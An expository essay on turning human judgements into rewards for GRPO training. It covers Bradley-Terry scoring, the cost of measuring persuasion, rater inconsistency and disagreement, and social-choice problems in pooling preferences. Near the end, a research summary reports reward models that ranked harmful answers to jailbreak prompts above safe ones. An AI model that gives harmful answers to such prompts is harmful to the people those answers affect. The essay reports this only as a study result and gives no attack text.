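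Order is a smaller problem with human readers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, possibly because stronger models had written more of the second responses. Voters on the French website chose the first answer 49.94% of the time. A trainer can also cancel order effects by shuffling each pair, but shuffling doesn't separate length from quality.

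Ratings and choices can contradict each other. Bansal and colleagues collected both for 500 pairs of answers, and the results matched for only 40.6% of them. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but 14.2% were reversals. When neither format resulted in a tie, the two disagreed about a third of the time. The HelpSteer2 raters were far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between their preferences and the differences in their helpfulness ratings. But they had rated both responses just before choosing, and probably kept their choices consistent with those ratings.

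### From choices to scores

GRPO needs a score for each text, and a choice only shows which of two texts won. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each text a score s and ties the gap between two scores to the chance of being preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that a known split of readers implies:

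s_A − s_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If 70% of readers prefer text A to text B, the gap between their scores is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. If 70% also prefer B to a third text C, the gap between A and C is about 1.69, and the model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. The formula can therefore place many texts on one scale even when readers have compared only some of the pairs.

In practice a trainer has a pile of individual choices and fits the scores by reducing a loss. For each choice, the loss is

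loss = −ln σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The loss is small when the chosen text already scores well above the rejected one, and large when the scores have them the wrong way round. Suppose 100 readers compare A and B, and 70 choose A:

| Score gap (A minus B) | Loss for a reader who chose A | Loss for a reader who chose B | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
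| 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.73 |

The average is lowest at 0.85. A wider gap would please the 70 slightly more but cost too much on the other 30.

These choices determine only the gaps between scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no probability, so the data can't rule it out. Zilinskas and colleagues set the average model's rating at 1,000 only as a reference point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct. Readers normally compare texts written for the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary starting point. A charity appeal that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax essay that scores 2. This causes little trouble in GRPO, which subtracts the average score for the prompt and so removes any constant added to all the scores for that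 prompt.

The size of a gap reflects how many people prefer A, or how reliably they do, rather than how much better A is. A small improvement that everyone notices therefore produces a very large gap. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling mistake to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the formula would treat the corrections as equally valuable. The paper adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair. The trainer usually can't observe a figure such as 70% and must infer it from choices between other texts.

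One remedy is to ask how strongly the reader prefers the winner. Lambert notes that trainers have often collected this information and then recorded only which response won. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept it by multiplying the training loss by 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, ordinary or strong preference. Their reward model scored 92.7 on a standard test, compared with 91.5 when training ignored strength. A model trained on ratings of the same responses scored 93.0, so the choice between ratings and preferences mattered little there.

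Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The five reported that this took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts were more than noise, although a model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage in predicting them. The payments were also hypothetical, so people could name a high price without having to pay it.

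### Why a changed mind is harder to score

Someone who wants to reward actual persuasion has to measure opinions, and the simplest way is to ask people the same question before and after they read a text. Suppose a reader's support for better conditions on pig farms rises from 40 to 46 out of 100 after reading an appeal. The appeal may have caused the rise, but the reader may also have thought harder about the question the second time, moved the slider carelessly or guessed what the researcher hoped to see. The scale also limits how much change can be recorded, since a reader who starts at 97 can add only 3 points, however good the appeal is.

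Randomly assigning people to a control group accounts for second thoughts, which affect both groups alike. It is less effective against the wish to please, because people who read an appeal about pigs can guess the hoped-for answer, while a control group that read about recycling cannot. Comparing two appeals for the same cause is safer, since both sets of readers can make the same guess. GRPO needs only this comparison between drafts. Subtracting a control group's average from every draft's score would leave the advantages unchanged, so a trainer can rank drafts without a control group. The trainer still needs one to find out whether any of the drafts persuades people.

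None of this produces a reliable score for one conversation. In a pairwise choice, one reader sees both texts and reports the difference directly. When the measure is belief change, the trainer can observe a reader's opinion after appeal A, but not the counterfactual, which is the opinion the same reader would have had after seeing appeal B instead. Showing B afterwards does not reveal it, because A has already influenced the reader. The trainer has to compare the reader with other people who saw B, and people's opinions differ for many reasons unrelated to the appeals.

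An illustrative calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose opinions after reading have a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale, and appeal A is truly 2 points more effective than B. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula for the number of readers per appeal is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² ≈ 2,450

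The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The two appeals together need about 4,900 readers. At seven minutes each, roughly the length of the conversations in the petition experiments, that is about 570 hours, which would cost about $8,000 at $14 an hour. A pairwise choice needs far fewer readers, but it shows only which appeal they prefer. If readers truly split 70 to 30, about 47 are enough to show that A is ahead with the same confidence, and even a 55 to 45 split needs only about 780.

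The contrast with Go is extreme, since the rules scored about 170 of AlphaZero's finished games every second.

If a trainer saved money by giving each draft a single reader, the better appeal would score higher only about 52% of the time, assuming the same figures.

The calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Training does not require certainty about every pair of drafts, because random errors tend to cancel over many updates. Researchers can also ask for readers' opinions before they read the appeal. If those opinions have a correlation of 0.8 with the opinions readers give afterward, adjusting for them cuts the number of readers per appeal to about 880. The number needed also falls with the square of the difference between appeals, so if one appeal is 10 points better than another, fewer than 100 readers each are enough. Drafts may differ that much early in training. Even so, having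 one person spend seven minutes on each output that R1-Zero trained on would take more than 600,000 hours.

### The same rater on another day

People also sometimes change their judgments when they compare the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study where people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". They could reply "about the same", so some of the changes were from a preference to a tie.

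Under a simple model that ignores ties, a 68% repeat rate means that one choice in five goes against the reader's own usual preference. The model assumes that a reader leans towards one answer in each pair and picks it with probability p on any given day. The reader then makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. This doesn't include any disagreement between readers. The sample is small, so the true repeat rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

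In a larger test, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices across three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Some of the changes looked like noise, perhaps from tiredness or wandering attention, but some people seem to have changed how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients. A trainer would want to average out the noise but might want to follow a real change of mind, and can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

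Raters repeat some judgements more consistently than others. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rescored a pair after a delay, with the order reversed, their scores never changed by more than one point. This may be because judging similarity is more like describing something than expressing a taste. It is also easier to stay within one point than to pick the same winner twice.

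How consistently people choose between two texts depends on the texts as well as the reader. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that a label is more likely to be correct when the rater is more able or the two responses differ more in quality. A trainer can therefore get more accurate labels by finding better raters or by showing raters pairs that differ more in quality. Such pairs become harder to find if the policy's responses grow more alike during training.

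In recent datasets, researchers have mostly tried to improve the raters and then filter their answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each of 40,476 pairs of responses. Raters needed relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. They chose one of six levels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. For each pair, the team kept the three judgements that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those were more than two steps apart.

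Using several raters reduces the effect of random errors. If three people share an underlying preference and each picks it 80% of the time, the majority will pick it about 90% of the time. But people can use the same scale differently, even with careful instructions. For example, raters hired through one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another, who judged the non-English responses, gave ratings clustered near the middle. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the non-English questions may have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

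After filtering, agreement between HelpSteer3 raters was 0.89, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure measures how well different people agree and does not measure whether one person would give the same answer next week. Filtering accounts for much of the agreement. In the earlier HelpSteer2 data, which went through nearly the same steps, agreement was 0.49 before any filtering and 0.84 after the team dropped outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs. Leaving out pairs whose average showed no clear winner raised it to 0.88.

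Filtering makes sense for factual questions, where a rater whose score is an outlier has often missed an error. It is riskier for persuasiveness or prose style. Suppose four raters compare two short stories and give scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first story. The three closest scores span four steps, so the filter removes the pair. The raters may have been careless, or the stories may appeal to different people.

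## How far raters disagree, and why

More raters will help if disagreement comes from carelessness, but they won't resolve differences in taste. A trainer therefore needs to know how much raters disagree, and how much of that disagreement would remain if everyone took more care.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If two readers each call 85% of essays unpersuasive, they will agree on most essays even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

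kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often raters would agree if each kept their usual share of yeses but assigned them at random. Suppose two readers judge whether each of 100 essays is persuasive. They disagree about 20 essays, and each reader says yes to 10 of those.

| | Both say yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
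|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes is common | 40 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Yes is rare | 5 | 75 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When yes is rare, each reader says yes to 15 items in 100, so two readers would agree 74.5% of the time by chance (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85). Their actual agreement is barely higher.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

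*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha can handle several raters, missing answers and different kinds of scale. On a rating scale, it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, can be low even when raters mostly agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and a version of kappa for several raters was 0.41. A statistic that depends less on how common each answer is was 0.85 for the same answers.

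Alpha also falls when one rater is stricter than another. If one reader marks three stories 1, 2 and 3 and another marks them 3, 4 and 5, their marks correlate perfectly but have an alpha of 0. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the output of eight text-generating systems. Their scores had correlations of about 0.17 but an alpha of only 0.014, partly because their average marks ranged from 2.86 to 4.35. In GRPO, differences in strictness do harm only when different people score different drafts for the same prompt.

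### How often people choose differently

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's choices between summaries, in one of the projects that established the method. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that the annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement was similarly modest in early data for chat assistants. Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement with their annotators in 2022. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators judged items from that dataset and matched the original choice 59% of the time. The new annotators' alpha was 0.25.

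Later datasets have several judgements for each pair of responses, so researchers can see where people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two of these datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). They counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

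Which model looks best also depends on who rates it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening message. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Even the most popular model among Americans was their top choice only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among four.

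In PRISM, the choice of raters affected who benefited. When 100 white Americans chose the model instead of a representative group of 100, the expected result was better for the American sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members. Because participants wrote their own messages, PRISM can't fully separate differences in taste from differences in what people talked about. The rankings also varied a good deal by chance when samples were small.

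Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided the problem of differing topics by giving the same prompts to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests. Three of the responses differed in the values they expressed, for example by offering religious or secular comfort to someone who is grieving. Most people's choices averaged near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people towards each extreme.

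The 21 language models they tested varied far less. Their English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Raters can't express a preference for something they never see, so their agreement may be high simply because the candidate texts are alike. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four responses with diverse values at once, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

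### Writing, jokes and arguments

Trained readers sometimes agree with each other about literary prose much more than ordinary readers do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked professional-level writers and AI models to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 graduates of leading creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public chose between a human passage and an AI one without knowing which was which.

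When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the graduates' kappa for writing quality was 0.41, while the public's was 0.08, hardly better than chance. The reported odds ratios imply that the graduates chose the AI passage for quality about a quarter of the time and the public about 57% of the time, so a trainer who recruited only one group would have rewarded different prose depending on which group it was.

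The graduates may have agreed partly because they could recognise AI prose. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a passage, the less likely they were to choose it, partly because of its clichés. But recognition can't fully explain their agreement, because their agreement on quality rose to 0.67 when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on each author's books, even though the detector missed 97% of the resulting passages. The graduates chose these AI passages 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the public. Similar training may also have given the graduates similar tastes, in which case their agreement doesn't make them better judges of what other readers would enjoy.

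Expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts chose the funnier of two captions for New Yorker cartoons. Two experts picked at random would agree 77% of the time when the captions were far apart in an existing ranking (10th against 1,000th), and 68% when they were closer (30th against 300th). University instructors agreed much less in *Exposía* (2026), where two graded each draft research proposal and peer review on detailed criteria. Alpha was 0.20, although raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.79. Uneven use of the scale explains some of that gap. On proposals, the instructors agreed least about content criteria, such as motivation and methodology.

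By contrast, people can agree fairly well about writing in some settings. The annotators for *ICLE++* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.76 when they scored the overall quality of student essays. Agreement on persuasiveness was lower in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), where crowd workers who compared debaters on rhetorical appeal reached an alpha of 0.19.

### Why raters differ

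Some disagreement comes from carelessness. The researchers who compared summaries in 2020 raised their agreement to about 95% by discussing their choices, which suggests that they had often overlooked something the first time. But people also give in during discussions, so some of the increase may not have come from correcting mistakes.

Unclear instructions are another cause. The *ICLE++* annotators thought they would have agreed more with extra worked examples and a description of every half-point on the scale. A request to the model can be unclear too. Told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another printed a command prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a sample of split pairs and sorted them by apparent cause:

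| Apparent cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | Different layouts for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | The database server | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
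| Style of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Error in a response | A false statement about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair could have several causes. Errors in responses appeared in at most a quarter of the split pairs, and even there some raters may have noticed the error but minded it less than others did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. They also sorted only split pairs, so we can't tell whether differences in length are any less common when raters agree.

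Raters can also split evenly because they have no preference. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts with several good answers, such as a question about the best season, from pairs of responses that say the same thing, such as "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris". Raters may strongly prefer summer or autumn, but they have little reason to prefer either sentence about Paris. If each pair splits raters evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of zero between the two responses' scores in both cases.

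Raters' values affect their ratings most on contested subjects. Participants in the PRISM survey largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, but agreed much less about the importance of creativity or of reflecting participants' own values. People of different backgrounds who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, rated the answers differently.

### What averaging can fix

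The usual remedy for disagreement is to average over more raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of a single rater, roughly the correlation between two people's scores:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability r is 0.3, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.81, by the Spearman-Brown formula. With three raters, it is only 0.56. The datasets surveyed in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) often have three to five judgements per argument, and sometimes ten or more. Averaging works well if single raters are already fairly consistent. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one annotator's grades had an alpha of 0.57, while the panel averages had a reliability of 0.80, about what the formula predicts for three people.

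The formula treats each score as a true value plus independent error. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, it still predicts how closely a second panel from the same population would reproduce the average. But the average then describes the population's overall taste, which few people in it may share, rather than estimating a value that each rater was trying to measure.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, three raters scored texts from eight systems. The systems' average scores differed by far more than random error could explain, but each rater favoured different systems. Once that disagreement was taken into account, the systems' averages were indistinguishable. Having the same three people score more texts would have made the ranking more precise, but would not have shown whether other raters would agree with it.

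### Shared and personal taste

Psychologists separate taste from error by asking people to rate the same things, such as paintings, twice. If everyone favours the same paintings, their taste is shared. If one person favours paintings both times that others don't, that is personal taste. Unpredictable changes between the two ratings count as error.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and then rate them again a week later. They told half the women to follow their own taste, and those ratings varied for these reasons:

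| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 16% | 45% |
| Personal taste | 47% | 26% |
| Some people giving higher marks overall | 13% | 10% |
| Error | 23% | 18% |

When the same woman rated the paintings twice, her two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.71, while two different women's ratings had a correlation of about 0.2. Personal taste accounted for about twice as much of the variation in ratings as error did, so most of the disagreement would have remained even if the women had rated more carefully. Differences between the sessions accounted for a small part of the variation.

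Averaging the ratings hid almost all of this disagreement. With about 47 women in each group and a correlation of 0.2 between one woman's ratings and another's, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.92 for the group's average, the same figure that Leder and colleagues found. Even a perfect measure of that average would account for only about a fifth of the variation in one woman's ratings. A trainer who saw only the 0.92 might miss this and think the paintings had a well-measured quality.

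The other half of the women had to rate the pictures as people in general would. For paintings, personal taste's share of shared and personal taste combined fell only from 74% to 68%, and error rose. Telling raters to set their own preferences aside may therefore do little to reduce the influence of personal taste on ratings of a quality like literary style.

How much people's tastes agree depends on what they are judging. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recalculated how closely each person's ratings in an earlier study of images followed the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.31 for artworks, about 0.4 for architecture, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.85 for faces. The order varies between studies. A study of twins, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*,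 found more agreement about scenes than about faces, though agreement was again lowest for abstract images. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, researchers commonly find that personal taste explains at least half of the variation in aesthetic judgements.

Two people can have different tastes without wanting opposite things. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten datasets with about 20,000 raters to distinguish differences in degree from opposite preferences. In judging faces, people gave different weight to the same features but almost never preferred the opposite end of a scale. In judging art, they varied along a line from abstract to figurative, and 28% fell on the opposite side from the average rater, though they were the tail of a continuous spread rather than a separate group. Shared taste was weakest for jokes, but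 allowing for opposite preferences barely improved predictions of people's ratings. Higashi warns that this test can miss such preferences.

If readers differ only in how much they value vivid detail, training a policy to add it will please nearly everyone to some degree. But if a quarter of readers dislike it, the same training raises the average reward while making the writing worse for that quarter.

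The number of raters whose tastes oppose the average also depends on who does the rating. When 129 students in Japan and China judged some of the same artworks, hardly any had such tastes. Recruiting by demographic group might not capture the variety of tastes, because in the original art sample a rater's taste revealed little about their age, sex or interest in art. Higashi could, however, estimate someone's taste from 10 to 20 of their own judgements. These studies cover pictures, voices and jokes, so they give only indirect evidence about prose. Disagreement about short stories seems more like disagreement about paintings than about faces.

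### When the average is good enough

Raters can disagree a great deal and still produce a stable average. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, the overall ranking of 22 debaters remained highly stable despite the alpha of 0.19. Bruder and colleagues describe two earlier experiments on pop singing in which listeners' ratings had an alpha of only 0.16, yet the voices' average ratings in Germany and the United States were highly correlated. A trainer who wants a voice or style for a broad audience could reasonably use such an average.

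Averaging across people may work better for persuasion than for taste. People who disagree about how persuasive an appeal sounds may still change their views by similar amounts after reading it. If so, the appeal that works best on average works best for nearly everyone. Tailoring messages to individuals has so far added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. This supports the idea, though only indirectly, because models may simply be poor at tailoring.

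A stable ranking is also easier to get for debaters than for drafts, because each debater is judged many times and debaters can differ widely in skill. GRPO compares a few drafts from the same model, each judged only a few times, and the drafts may differ mainly in length, tone or formatting, which are among the things people disagree about most.

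## Combining judgements that conflict

GRPO needs one number for each draft, so when readers disagree, the trainer has to combine their judgements. Trainers usually pool everyone's choices and fit Bradley-Terry scores as if one person had made them all.

### When the minority cares more

Suppose 60% of readers slightly prefer ending A of a short story, and 40% strongly prefer ending B. The first group gets a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B. The second gets 10 from B and 0 from A.

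If everyone votes for the ending they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B. A model trained on the votes learns to write endings like A, although B's average benefit is nearly seven times as large.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

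These averages assume that we can compare how much different people care, which economists have long disputed. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's. Others reply that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when a doctor treats the patient in most pain first. Asking readers what they would pay, as Whitfill and Slocum did, provides a common unit, but a rich reader may offer more than a poorer reader who cares more.

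Choosing between two texts by vote doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the same result as assuming that all readers care equally. If we rescale each reader's benefits to run from 0 to 1, A's average becomes 0.6 and B's becomes 0.4, which are their shares of the vote.

Measuring persuasion by experiment partly avoids this dispute. Suppose appeal A moves 60% of readers by 1 point on a 100-point scale of agreement, and appeal B moves the other 40% by 10 points. B has the larger average effect, and a campaigner can use this without deciding how much anyone benefits. But if the trainer asked readers which appeal persuaded them more, most would still choose A.

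### When preferences run in a circle

Now suppose three equal groups of readers rank three texts like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Even if each reader ranks three texts consistently, the majority's preferences can form a circle, with two thirds of readers preferring A to B, two thirds preferring B to C, and two thirds preferring C to A. No set of scores can represent these preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the fitted model predicts an even split for every pair.

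GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards, and if a reward model's scores differed slightly by chance, the policy would learn from those chance differences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how voting theory applies to training, describes a different target, a mix of texts that no other mix beats on average. For these three texts, that means producing each one a third of the time.

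### What the fitted scores count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when pooled judgements involve "hidden context", the fitted scores rank texts by their Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. A text's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen rival.

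Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one text's score slightly cannot reduce the loss. For each text y, this requires that

average over rivals z of σ(s_y − s_z) = average over rivals z of P(y preferred to z)

The left side is the win rate for y predicted from the scores, and the right side is y's actual win rate, or Borda count. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, texts with higher Borda counts must have higher scores.

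The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each text that can vary freely, but a real reward model scores all texts with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a further proof that some simple reward models can score one text below another even when every rater prefers the first.

According to the survey, the Borda count favours texts that most people find acceptable over texts that some love and others hate. This may suit a public health leaflet, but it could make a model's fiction bland.

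A text's Borda count also depends on which other texts it is ranked against. For example, we could add a copy of B with a spelling mistake to the earlier pair of story endings. Everyone prefers B to the copy, and A's supporters prefer A to both.

| Text | Borda count with A and B only | After adding the copy | If A's supporters claim to prefer the copy to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
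| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Copy of B | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |

B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the rewards can depend on which answers happen to be sampled. One proposed correction gives less weight to texts that are very similar to many others, but the trainer must then decide how to measure similarity.

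The last column shows that A's supporters can restore their lead by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to lie whenever a trainer pools their choices. This incentive probably matters little when paid strangers compare recipes, but it could matter if activists rated political answers.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every way of combining rankings has some defect of this kind. He considered rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a collective ranking. He showed that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

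- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Pooled Bradley-Terry scores break the second condition, as the misspelt copy shows.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that rely on rankings alone, so a rule that also uses the strength of people's preferences can escape it, if those strengths can be compared between people. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two texts, so it can't explain why the vote and the average benefit disagreed about the story endings. It also doesn't rule out random mixes of texts or giving different texts to different people. People sometimes read more into the theorem, as when *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a way to model the strength of preferences, cites Arrow for the view that no single rule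 can fully represent plural values.

Not every group of readers will have the problem the theorem describes. For example, if readers differ only in how long they like an appeal to be, and each likes it less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

### How much average benefit can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how badly training on comparisons can serve people on average. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the average benefit from the best possible policy to the average benefit from the trained one. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy could give people half the average benefit that the best one would.

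The calculation assumes that everyone's benefits lie on a shared scale from 0 to 1, so it takes for granted that we can compare intensities. It also assumes that each reader's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that reader's own benefits, and that a number β sets how reliably readers pick the text they prefer. If there are unlimited readers who each make one comparison, and many possible texts, no method can guarantee a distortion below

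(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

For pooled Bradley-Terry scores, Gölz and colleagues proved that distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing a text that is better by 0.1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable readers make the worst case worse. A reader who always picks the text they prefer, however slight the preference, reveals nothing about how much they care. Votes reflect strength of preference only when readers with slight preferences sometimes pick the other text. If we divide the benefits of the story endings by 10 to fit this scale and set β to 10, A's supporters choose A only 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost always choose B. A then gets about 44% of the votes, and B wins.

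These figures are worst cases, and the loss in ordinary data may be much smaller. But they leave out the limit that keeps a policy close to its reference copy. With that limit, the distortion of pooled scores can grow exponentially with β, whereas Nash learning, which trains directly on the pairwise preferences, still achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion.

Asking each reader for a second comparison can also help. One comparison per person cannot distinguish readers who are all indifferent from readers who are evenly split between strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, reveal the whole range of preferences. The trainer would have to record who made each choice.

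### Keeping disagreement in the score

A reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each text instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on this data without including which instruction each rater had followed. They then checked whether the models rated harmful answers above safe ones in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

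An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer did worse, at 32.1%, but the rate fell to 13.4% when the team scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. With this scoring, the model picked the more helpful answer to harmless questions 66.2% of the time, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

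Recent work suggests that such models detect real divisions among raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that predicted distributions had several peaks more often when raters were divided. But choices alone cannot fully determine a distribution. In models that predict a mean and a spread, doubling every mean and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels, which requires collecting more data.

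The larger objection is that GRPO still needs a single number, so the trainer has to decide how to reduce the distribution to one. Scoring by the low end makes sense when some raters think an answer is dangerous, but for short stories it would penalise anything that a few readers hate.

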